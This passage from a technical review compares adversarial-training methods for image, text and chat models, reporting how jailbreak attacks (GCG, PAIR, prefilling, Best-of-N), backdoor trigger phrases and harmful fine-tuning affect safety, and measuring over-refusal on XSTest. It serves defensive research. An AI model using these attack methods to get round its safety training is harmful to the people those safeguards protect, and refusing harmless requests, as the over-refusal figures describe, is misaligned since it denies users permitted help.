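Gowal and colleagues also increased the training radius by 10% while keeping K at 10. On the standard images, this improved accuracy under attack by 0.9 points, more than the six extra steps did, but clean accuracy fell to 82.1%. With the extra images, the larger radius added 0.3 points, slightly less than the extra steps did.

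Researchers have since run step sweeps on language models, both on text classifiers, described below, and on chat models, which the next section covers.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The network trained with K = 1 did worst in the sweep, both under attack and on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues had already seen this with the fast gradient sign method. At a large radius, their one-step networks did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to multi-step attacks. They attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that a one-step attack produces. At a smaller radius, one-step training is reasonable because the loss is often nearly linear, so one step lands close to where several steps would.

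*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) studied catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been getting more robust under one-step training suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks. The training loss doesn't show this because it is computed on the one-step attack, which no longer fools the network. A developer would notice only by running an attack with more steps.

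Feedback between the two loops plausibly explains the suddenness. Once the loss curves enough for the single step to overshoot the worst point, the update no longer lowers the loss there. The loss can then curve further, so the next attack misses by more.

The 33.5% attacked accuracy for K = 1 does not rule out such a collapse, because Gowal and colleagues tested each network with a 40-step attack throughout training and kept the version that did best. If a run collapsed late, their result would come from a version saved before the collapse. They credit Wong and colleagues with showing that one-step training can produce robust networks, but warn that without special care, training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks with misleading gradients.

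*Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports one-step adversarial training on BERT, a language model that researchers adapt to labelling tasks. The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Training with a one-step attack on the embeddings barely changed clean accuracy, which was 92.5%, compared with 92.4% without adversarial training. Accuracy under TextBugger, an attack that alters words and spellings, rose only from 38.5% to 39.6%. The paper does not report this model's accuracy under an embedding attack with many steps, so catastrophic overfitting remains possible.

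### Robust overfitting from too many training updates

In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter studied a failure of the outer loop that they call robust overfitting. The attack stays the same, but after enough training updates the network becomes less robust on new images while still improving on its training images.

Gowal and colleagues show the effect with K fixed at 10. Doubling training on the standard images from 200 to 400 passes (about 78,000 to 156,000 updates) lowered attacked accuracy from 50.8% to 50.2% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 83.1%. With the extra images, doubling the length of training lowered attacked accuracy from 58.4% to 57.0%, while clean accuracy went from 90.9% to 91.1%. Extra updates can therefore reduce robustness without reducing clean accuracy. The damage at the end of training was probably larger than these figures,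 because they again kept the best version from each run.

When robustness falls late in training, the fix depends on whether the cause is catastrophic overfitting or robust overfitting. More attack steps make catastrophic overfitting less likely, but robust overfitting appears even with ten steps, and developers usually address it by stopping training earlier.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues also tested whether training length affected BERT's robustness, using 30 attack steps and a method described below. Robustness tended to rise slowly over ten passes through the data, with no sign of robust overfitting. Ten passes is short compared with the image experiments, so this is weak evidence that text classifiers don't overfit this way.

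### Two or three steps that improved ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually made image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, but it often made text classifiers more accurate on unaltered text. Some researchers used it on text classifiers solely to improve that accuracy.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, perturbed the word embeddings of BERT and its relatives while adapting them to language tasks. Their method also changes how the outer loop uses the attack. Ordinary K-step training computes the weight gradient only at the final perturbation. FreeLB computes it at each step, for almost no extra cost, and averages the results:

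$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y).$$

With K = 3, the model trains on a random starting perturbation and on the perturbations after one and two steps. Increasing K therefore strengthens the attack and adds training points, but the model still trains on the weaker perturbations. With K = 30, the average training point has had 14.5 steps.

FreeLB raised a small BERT model's overall score on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the overall score of RoBERTa, a larger and better-trained relative, by 0.3 points. On one GLUE task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, RoBERTa's score rose from 67.6 to 71.1.

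Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tuned the settings for each task and chose two or three attack steps, but they did not publish how results changed with the number of steps, K. On several tasks, the steps combined were too short to reach the edge of the allowed radius. For example, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, three steps of 0.03 could travel only 0.09 within a radius of 0.15. More steps of that size would have made the attack stronger. Small step counts have remained the convention, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses FreeLB with K = 3 as a baseline.

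Three-step training with FreeLB also made RoBERTa less sensitive to much longer attacks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested the model on three tasks with a 2,000-step attack on the embeddings, and the median rise in loss was smaller after FreeLB than after ordinary training on all three. On the grammar task, the median rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB, 0.00061 after ordinary training, and 0.0128 after standard projected gradient training with the same number of steps as FreeLB. Whether training with few steps protects a text model against longer attacks can therefore depend on how the training uses those steps.

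Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) needed only one attack step in *SMART*. They kept the ordinary loss on unaltered text and added a penalty on how much a small perturbation changes the model's prediction. The step size (0.001) was a hundred times the perturbation radius (0.00001), so a single step moved most of the important coordinates to the edge of the allowed range. More steps could have changed the direction of the perturbation but would hardly have changed its size.

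SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on the sentence-inference task above, and from 92.9% to 93.0% on film-review sentences. These gains do not come from the attack alone, because SMART also penalises the model for moving its predictions too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This penalty works much like the KL version of the retain loss. The scores measure accuracy on unaltered text, so they do not show whether one-step training leaves a model vulnerable to longer attacks.

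### FreeLB++ and thirty steps without a radius

The gains in ordinary accuracy came with little protection against real attacks. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences for BERT against attacks that replace words. One such attack, TextFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. In classifying news stories by topic, BERT with ordinary training had an accuracy of 94.5% on clean text and 19.1% under TextFooler, compared with 94.7% and 31.6% with FreeLB.

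Li and colleagues then created FreeLB++ by removing the radius from FreeLB and raising the number of steps, apparently to 30 for the news stories and 10 for IMDb, a collection of film reviews. (They write "step size" where they seem to mean the number of steps.) On the news stories, FreeLB++ reached 95.1% clean accuracy and 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler. On IMDb, it raised clean accuracy from 92.1% with ordinary training to 93.2%, and accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 45.3%. On the news stories, however, it scored lower than the original FreeLB (41.8% versus 43.9%) under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose the replacement words.

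Without a radius, an attack with thirty steps can go ten times as far as one with three. Li and colleagues also varied the radius, ε, separately. With standard projected gradient training on the news stories, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with ε = 0.01, 43.6% with ε = 0.1 and 45.2% with ε = 1. Removing the radius altogether made no further difference. Most of the benefit credited to extra steps in FreeLB++ therefore seems to come from letting the attack go further.

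In their sweep over K, clean accuracy was highest at 5 steps and accuracy under attack was highest at 30. Both fell at higher counts. When a version trained only on the final perturbation, its accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps. FreeLB++ may have tolerated more steps because its averaging lets the early, weak perturbations keep contributing to each update.

Li and colleagues suggest that beyond the peak, the attacked examples no longer resemble the originals and the model learns from the wrong kind of data. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes one way this can happen. After enough steps, a perturbed embedding may lie closer to another word's embedding than to its own. That word may not be a synonym, so the original label may no longer fit the sentence. In the paper's experiments, too many steps caused frequent substitutions of this kind and made FreeLB++ training less effective.

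Zhu, Gu and colleagues repeated the test on film-review sentences and on IMDb with up to 50 steps:

| Training of BERT | Sentences, clean | Sentences, TextFooler | IMDb, clean | IMDb, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 32.8% | 91.2% | 30.7% |
| FreeLB++, K = 10 | 93.3% | 41.9% | 92.1% | 39.5% |
| FreeLB++, K = 30 | 93.4% | 45.6% | 92.3% | 49.8% |
| FreeLB++, K = 50 | 92.0% | 45.5% | 92.3% | 50.2% |

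Going from 30 to 50 steps added almost no robustness on either dataset. The paper concludes that the extra steps also hurt accuracy, but this table only weakly supports that claim. Clean accuracy fell only on the short sentences, by 1.4 points, or about 12 of the 872 test examples. It did not fall on the 25,000 IMDb test reviews.

They think the loss occurs because a long attack pushes examples so far across the decision boundary that the other label becomes correct. To illustrate this, they swapped words until a classifier changed its answer, then trained a new model only on the altered sentences with their original labels. The new model fitted those sentences almost perfectly but got only about 15% of ordinary test sentences right, far worse than guessing between two labels. When they restored just the last swapped word in each sentence and trained a model on those versions, it scored about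 93%. This is an extreme case because the training data contained no unaltered sentences. The experiment also differs from FreeLB++, which moves embeddings instead of swapping words.

They then used the restored sentences as additional starting points for the embedding attack. With a single step, this gave 45.8% accuracy under TextFooler on the short sentences, about the same as FreeLB++ with 50 steps, and 92.8% clean accuracy. A good starting point can therefore replace many gradient steps, though the step count leaves out the word search that had already brought those sentences close to the boundary.

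### Why the effect on ability can change sign

For a text classifier, ability means accuracy on the task it is trained for. Each attacked example is a slightly altered input from that task with the correct label, so adversarial training can teach the model to ignore irrelevant variation in later inputs. Jiang and colleagues designed SMART for cases where a large pre-trained model overfits a small set of labelled examples, and its gains mostly fit that purpose. SMART added 0.1 points on the film-review sentences, which have about 67,000 training examples, and 4.4 points on the grammar task, which has 8,500. In the image experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, the gains also depended on training data being scarce.

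For a chat model, the attacked examples are harmful requests, and learning to refuse a request for a bomb recipe does little to improve its answers about history or programming. The toward loss may even train the model to give one fixed refusal, and the away loss lowers the probability of harmful responses without supplying better ones. Ordinary chat data in the retain loss can protect or improve utility, but that gain would not come from the attack. More attack steps therefore have fewer ways to help a chat model's ability than a classifier's, and more ways to damage it.

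The size of the perturbation also matters. A perturbation that preserves a sentence's meaning can add useful variation, but one that turns it into a different sentence trains the classifier incorrectly. FreeLB++ did not limit perturbations to a fixed radius, so they went from preserving meaning to changing it as the number of steps, K, grew. Its decline above 30 steps therefore does not imply that a chat model attacked within a fixed radius would decline at the same number of steps.

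The tests also measured different things. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues mostly adapted a separate copy of the model to each task and scored it on that task. A copy's score on film reviews would not have shown whether adversarial training had damaged the rest of what it knew. MMLU and MT-Bench are used to detect such damage in chat models, so the choice of tests may explain some of the difference in sign.

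## Step-count experiments on chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues used ten attack steps in all their main experiments on chat models, then repeated one experiment with a single step. That experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small chat model from Google, with CAPO, the method that needs no ordinary chat data. The comparison is early and small, but it tests two step counts on the same chat model.

### One step against ten

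| Training of Gemma-2B | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GCG successes on 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.9% | 71.4% | 41.5% | 28 |
| CAPO without an attack | 38.8% | 80.8% | 52.2% | 27 |
| CAPO, K = 1 | 36.4% | 66.8% | 36.5% | 3 |
| CAPO, K = 10 | 37.5% | 68.8% | 37.1% | 7 |

The model trained with one attack step lost slightly more general ability than the model trained with ten, but gained more robustness. With one step, MMLU fell by 2.5 points and the GCG attack's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%. With ten steps, MMLU fell by 1.4 points and GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 17.5%. These results lean slightly against the idea that fewer steps make training gentler.

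The likely reason is that Xhonneux and colleagues changed the step size along with the number of steps. They made the single step as long as the radius, so it reached the edge of the allowed region. The ten-step attack moved each coordinate of an embedding by 0.001 per step, within a radius of 0.1. The two numbers are in different units, so the published settings don't show whether ten small steps could reach the edge. If they fell short, the experiment compared a large, crude perturbation with a smaller, better-aimed one.

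Of the 40 prompts given to both models, seven broke the ten-step model and three broke the one-step model. The evidence for a real difference in robustness is strongest if those three were among the seven. Four prompts would then separate the models, all in favour of the one-step model. If each of the four had been equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. If the two sets of results were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points in favour of ten steps to 24 points in favour of one.

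The 1.1-point MMLU gap between the two models is weak evidence that either step count does more damage. Each model answered 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, or about 5,700 in total, and the choice of questions gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gap would have a standard error of about 0.9 points if the models had answered different questions, but they answered the same ones, so it is probably smaller. Training runs also differ by chance, and Xhonneux and colleagues trained each version only once. Sheshadri and colleagues ran similar methods three times each, and their error bars imply that MMLU varied between runs by about 0.5 points with embedding attacks on one model and 1.6 points with latent attacks on another.

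Xhonneux and colleagues call the one-step experiment preliminary, and they tested that model less thoroughly than the others. They give no MT-Bench score for it, although ten-step training lowered Gemma-2B's score from 5.76 to 4.58, a much larger loss than its MMLU result would suggest. They also attacked it only with GCG, whose results can be a poor guide to other attacks. When they trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, with CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 25% to 5%, but PAIR's stayed at 40%. (In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.)

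The result is evidence against catastrophic overfitting, a collapse in robustness that one-step training can cause in image classifiers, because GCG, a many-step attack, succeeded on only 3 of 40 prompts. A many-step attack on the embeddings would have been a closer test, since the model was adversarially trained in embedding space.

### Training without an attack

To test whether fine-tuning on refusals makes a model safer even without an attack, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO with zero attack steps (K = 0). GCG then succeeded on 27 of 40 prompts on Gemma-2B, one fewer than before training. On Phi-3-mini, GCG's successes rose from 10 to 11 after training without an attack, but fell from 10 to none after training with ten steps. The team also ran NPO, a preference method that only penalises the harmful answer, without an attack. GCG's successes stayed the same on Gemma-2B and fell by one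 on Phi-3-mini. In this set-up, almost all the robustness came from including an attack in training, and the tests on 40 prompts detected no difference between one step and ten.

The control also makes it harder to tell how much the attack itself lowers general ability. On Phi-3-mini, CAPO lowered MMLU by 4.1 points without an attack and by only 2.2 with ten steps, so the attack does not explain the loss of knowledge on that model. On Gemma-2B, CAPO without an attack barely changed MMLU and raised the two ARC scores by about ten points. Ten-step training therefore left Gemma-2B's ARC-Easy score 2.6 points below the original model's but 12 points below the control's. If fine-tuning alone can move a score by ten points, a two-point difference between one step and ten is weak evidence about the effect of K.

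### The radius and the preference target

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven versions of Gemma-2B with K fixed at ten, varying the radius ε between 0.00125 and 0.3 and the preference parameter β between 0 and 0.5. They measured robustness by the loss remaining after GCG's search. A high loss means that GCG could not make the harmful answer likely. The results ranged from highly robust models with no utility to models that were less robust than the original but scored slightly higher on MMLU.

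As β rose to 0.5, GCG's loss fell from 6.1 to 0.8, and MMLU rose from about 25%, which is chance, to 38%. CAPO's loss explains the direction of these changes. Its target for h, the model's extra preference for refusal, is 1/(2β), so lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the target from 1 to 10. With a small β, training therefore keeps widening the gap between refusal and compliance long after the model has begun to refuse.

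The paper gives contradictory results for the radius, ε. The main text reports that larger radii gave more robustness and less utility, as theory would predict. In the appendix, however, GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to nearly zero as ε grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, while the MMLU score rose from zero to about 39%. That would mean larger radii made the model less robust and more capable.

The main text is more plausible. Xhonneux and colleagues used a radius of 0.1 for their main Gemma-2B model, which withstood GCG on 33 of 40 prompts. A GCG loss near zero at the same radius would mean the attack nearly always made the harmful answer likely. The appendix probably reverses the order of the radii. Either way, the lowest MMLU score was zero, well below chance, which suggests the model no longer gave answers in a form the test could score.

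Sweeping the radius and β moved MMLU by up to 39 points, compared with about one point for reducing the number of steps, K, from ten to one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the radius and β, because the sweeps included settings too extreme for practical use. Even so, K seems to have little effect once the attack can use the whole radius.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' loss under a continuous attack and their loss under GCG. This supports training on embeddings to protect against text attacks. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high gives with only four models.

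### Latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT with a control that did much better without an attack. Their baseline, refusal training, applies toward and away losses to harmful requests and leaves the input alone. They then added attacks on the embeddings and on activations at four layers. CAT's attack only tries to make the harmful answer ŷ more likely, but theirs also makes the refusal y less likely:

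$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\Big[-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here δ is the change to the activations. The second term makes the attack directly oppose both the toward loss and the away loss, which brings the method closer to the original worst-case objective. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta. Results for the trained versions are averages over three runs.

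| Training of Llama 3 8B | MMLU | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Compliance | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.8% | 0.839 | 100% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training, no attack | 63.9% | 0.836 | 100% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3% | 0.829 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training without attacks cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, whereas the no-attack control in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiment barely improved robustness. The two experiments used different models, data, losses and judges, so the difference could have many causes. The result shows that attacks during training are not always the main source of robustness. Against PAIR, however, refusal training alone made Llama 3 slightly less robust, and only the version trained with attacks improved on the original model.

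The attacks lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points, with a standard error of 0.9. With three runs, this result is suggestive but not conclusive. MT-Bench scores and compliance hardly changed.

On Llama 2 7B, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the embedding attack with and without the latent attacks. Adding the latent attacks raised compliance with harmless requests from 94.4% to 96.2% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586. They report that the combination was the most robust on average and that it beat R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, while using far less computation.

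Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 with an untargeted attack, which is designed only to prevent refusal, not to steer the model towards a particular harmful answer. This harmed general performance less than training with the targeted attack. The resulting model was about as robust or slightly less so under most attacks, but much weaker against prefilling and GCG. Changing an attack's aim can therefore make it both more damaging to ability and more useful for safety, with no change in K.

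Latent adversarial training (LAT) was also applied to two other problems, including backdoors, in which a secret phrase in the prompt switches off a model's safety training. Ordinary preference training on harmless answers mostly failed to remove five such backdoors when the trainers did not know the phrase. In one model, the secret phrase lowered a harmlessness score to −6.95. Preference training alone raised that score to −1.27, and preference training with LAT raised it to 2.78. Without the phrase, the model trained with LAT scored 3.92, slightly below the 4.13 of the model trained without it. LAT usually lowered MMLU scores by less than a point, but one of the ten models lost more than two points.

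The other problem was unlearning, or trying to remove specific knowledge from a model. Adding LAT to a method that makes a model forget the Harry Potter books lowered MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%. Adding it to RMU, which scrambles activations on dangerous biology and cybersecurity text, lowered MMLU by 1.2 points. Both additions made the unwanted knowledge harder to extract. However, LAT improved general scores when Sheshadri and colleagues combined it with gradient ascent, a cruder way of making a model forget.

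All these experiments compare an attack with no attack. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the radius by a sweep in every experiment, but they do not state how many steps their attack takes, so other teams have had to choose their own number. He and colleagues used eight for their text classifiers. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, ran LAT on four chat models with 16 steps, a radius of 6 and four weight updates per attack. They compared it with their own defence, which adjusts activations while the model is running and needs no fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, LAT was about as safe as their defence but kept markedly less utility. On the other three models, LAT was safer. A step count that works for one model may therefore not suit another.

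### Removing the radius and widening the prompts

More attack steps make the search around each training prompt more thorough, but some jailbreaks lie far from all of those prompts. For example, a model may refuse a request and then comply when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language, and a small perturbation of the original prompt may never reach those versions. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that training has to reduce both the error from attacks that miss the worst point near a prompt and the error from a set of prompts that covers too little of what users might write.

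Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces answers from prompts. A diffusion model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can start from a harmful answer and write prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model that they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. This gave them 1,600 prompts. They then trained on

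$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid\hat y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;\big(\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{KL}},$$

where p_diff is the diffusion model, ŷ is the harmful answer, y is the refusal and L_KL penalises drift from the original model on ordinary chat. The part in square brackets is the inner attack, which Hu and colleagues took from CAT with some changes. They removed the floors on the losses, and they set the radius to infinity so that they would have one setting fewer to tune.

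Only the number and size of the steps now limit the attack. It takes 20 steps on Llama 3 8B and 40 on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba. The step size is 0.1 for both, so the attack on Qwen can move twice as far. As in FreeLB++, raising the number of steps, K, makes the attack larger as well as more thorough.

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The table includes a version trained on the diffusion prompts with no inner attack, and a CAT model with DAT's changes to the losses and radius.

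| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT, ordinary prompts, K = 20 | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Diffusion prompts, no attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT, diffusion prompts, K = 20 | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

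Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, capitals and characters. Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous.

The inner attack and the diffusion prompts protected against different attacks. With the diffusion prompts fixed, adding 20 attack steps reduced Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to zero and GCG's from 20% to 8%, but did not help against inpainting. Keeping 20 steps and switching to the diffusion prompts reduced inpainting's success rate from 88% to 32%. With either change alone, the share of requests broken by at least one attack stayed at 88% or higher.

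The main downside of the 20 attack steps was more over-refusal, as the theory of trade-offs would suggest. Compliance on XSTest dropped by 7.2 points, while the MMLU score dropped by only half a point.

When Hu and colleagues raised the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while compliance stayed near 40%. The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. The model resisted inpainting on 39% of requests after training on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, compared with 46% after training on the single most effective prompt and 78% after training on the best 16.

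They support the approach with a theorem about the gap between the risk on real harmful prompts and the risk on generated ones:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\,\mathrm{TV},$$

where M is the largest size that the loss can reach and TV is the average distance, between 0 and 1, from the diffusion model's distribution of prompts to the true one. If TV were 0.1, the two risks could differ by at most a tenth of the loss's full range. The theorem does not cover the training that they actually ran. It needs a bounded loss, which the method no longer has without the floors, and keeping only the most effective prompts changes the distribution. It also assumes a perfect inner attack, so K does not appear in it.

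A more serious doubt is that the test may favor DAT, because DAT trains on prompts from a diffusion model and the inpainting attack uses such prompts too. Almost all of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from that attack. Under the other four, the two were within a few points of each other. Hu and colleagues found that diffusion prompts transferred between models far better than GCG suffixes did, which is some evidence that the prompts exploit weaknesses that models share. But their test suite has no attack that specifically rewrites requests in the past tense or translates them, although those cases motivated the method.

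On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT. It also lowered utility more than CAT did, with XSTest compliance at 46.4%, against 54.4% for CAT, and MMLU at 77.3%, against 78.7%. On Llama 3, DAT lowered utility no more than CAT did. Both methods used 20-step attacks on Llama 3, but on Qwen DAT used 40 steps while CAT still used 20. The extra distance that 40 steps allow could explain the difference, but the batch sizes also differed and each comparison covers a single model.

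Hu and colleagues varied both the number of attack steps and the weight on the KL penalty on Llama 3. They report that DAT balanced robustness and compliance better than the alternatives across these settings. They do not separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the penalty.

None of these experiments on chat models isolates the effect of the number of attack steps. Xhonneux and colleagues changed the step size along with the number of steps. Sheshadri and colleagues compared an attack with no attack. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the number of steps also determines how far the attack can go.

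### Testing with more effort than training

Testing a model with the same attack used in training mostly measures how well it learned to handle that attack. Image researchers therefore test with many more steps than they train with, and a real attacker can also use more steps.

Against chat models, simply trying again is also effective. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

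$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and more than 99.9% after a thousand. Hu and colleagues asked the original Llama 3 8B each harmful question 1,000 times, unaltered, and it gave at least one harmful answer to 33% of the questions.

They also retested the LAT version of Llama 3 released by Sheshadri and colleagues. In the original tests, six kinds of attack rarely succeeded, with GCG working on 0.9% of requests and PAIR on 3.3%. In the new tests, GCG succeeded on 9%, PAIR on 15%, and inpainting, which the original tests didn't include, on 94%. The two teams used different requests and settings, so greater effort doesn't account for the whole difference.

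Sheshadri and colleagues tested their LAT models on harmless requests that were easier than those in XSTest, and so missed most of the over-refusal. The models complied with 99.8% of the easier requests. On XSTest, Hu and colleagues found that the released LAT model complied with 44.4% of harmless requests, compared with 66.0% for the original model.

A step or attempt also takes very different amounts of computation in different attacks, so counting them doesn't give a common measure of effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes plotting the share of requests that an attack has broken against the computation it has used. It reports that breaking half the requests to Qwen2.5-7B took, on average, about 400 trillion arithmetic operations with GCG, 39 trillion with PAIR and 23 trillion with a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. A defence that stops only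 GCG would leave the model open to the other two, which need far less computation.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also show why an evaluator needs more than one kind of attack. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training through reinforcement learning. Within ten rounds, PAIR's success rate was 98% on the ordinary version and 75% on the safety-trained one, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ten steps is a very short run for GCG, so these figures may understate what an attacker could do with more steps. They cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences and broke them more than 90% of the time, although the defences' original tests had reported failure rates near zero.

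An evaluator can strengthen an attack by taking more steps within the same radius or by enlarging the radius. Extra steps show whether the shorter attack had stopped too early. A larger radius is a harder threat, and at some size every model should fail. Xhonneux and colleagues used this to check their attack. Within the training radius, their adversarially trained models resisted better than the originals. When they removed the radius limit, the attack's loss fell to zero on every model. If the unlimited attack had still failed, the likely cause would have been unreliable gradients, and the low success rates within the radius would not have been evidence of safety.

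## Experiments that simulate harmful fine-tuning

An attacker who has a model's weights can fine-tune away its safety training instead of looking for a jailbreak. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* notes that ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers can be enough. Each step of this attack is a weight update.

This means the inner loop needs far more compute. Seven or ten steps can imitate an attack on a photograph reasonably well, but a realistic fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands, and each one uses about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. A defender can't practically run a new attack of that length before every training update. PATCHER avoids this by reusing each attack many times.

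### How PATCHER reuses one attack

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that PATCHER's developers had first taught to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Training then ran in loops of four stages:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 300 steps on harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers.
2. Subtract the model's weights from the copy's weights. The difference is the attack, δ.
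3. Train the original model on safe answers for 1,000 updates, using the same δ throughout.
4. Discard δ and start the next loop from the newly trained model.

The loss in the third stage is

$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta)=w\,L_{+}(\theta+\delta)+(1-w)\,L_{+}(\theta),$$

where L₊ is the loss on the safe answers and w is a weight, set to 0.5. The model therefore learns to give the safe answer both with its own weights and with the displaced ones. PATCHER has no away loss, yet harmful answers became harder to learn in the simulated attacks as training went on.

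In fifteen loops, PATCHER makes 15,000 training updates and 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps. Ordinary safety training on the same data took one hour for 15,000 updates, so at that speed those attack steps alone would take about 300 hours. PATCHER took 2.25 hours, which roughly matches the number of gradients it computes. Each training update needs two gradients and each attack step needs one, for a total of 34,500, or 2.3 times the 15,000 that ordinary training needs.

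The attack and the training can also run at the same time on separate processors, with the attack starting from a slightly older copy of the model. This cut the time to 1.55 hours. After the attack described next, the success rate barely changed on one set of harmful requests (19.0% instead of 18.2%) but rose from 18.1% to 26.1% on another.

### Results after a 2,000-step attack

In a test of the finished PATCHER model, it was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K. Its attack success rate (ASR) on 250 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection was then 18.2%, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. The ASR was 18.1% compared with 38.8% on requests from BeaverTails, and 26.5% compared with 58.6% on requests from HEx-PHI. Larger models had higher rates both with and without PATCHER. For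 Llama 3 8B, PATCHER reduced the ASR on AdvBench from 90.7% to 56.4%.

The protection depended on the attacker's data. PATCHER nearly halved the AdvBench figure, from 70.4% to 37.1%, when the harmful examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, but only reduced it from 76.1% to 71.4% when they came from Toxic-DPO. All the simulated attacks in training had used a different dataset, BeaverTails, so PATCHER's protection was partly specific to that kind of fine-tuning.

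The size of the gap between PATCHER and ordinary safety training also depends on the judge. The figures above come from Qwen3-Max, a large language model that scored each answer from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as harmful. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* also reports scores from four other judges. With those judges, PATCHER's ASR on AdvBench was between 14.0% and 21.9%, close to the original figure, but the ASR for ordinary safety training was between 19.5% and 31.1%, far below the 56.0% from Qwen3-Max. PATCHER had the lower ASR with every judge, but its reduction in ASR shrank from about two-thirds with Qwen3-Max to less than a third with the others.

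A student also labelled 650 answers by hand and found 137 harmful, compared with 139 for Qwen3-Max. This match is less reassuring than it looks because the sample probably contained few answers from the ordinarily trained model, where the judges disagree. Qwen3-Max flagged only 21% of the sample, which is close to PATCHER's rate and far below the rate for ordinary training.

PATCHER gave some protection against attacks that don't change the model's weights. It cut the success rate of GCG, in a short run of 50 steps, from 53.5% to 15.0% of requests, and that of PAIR from 95.5% to 53.5%. It did at least as well against both attacks as latent adversarial training.

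### What GSM8K accuracy measures

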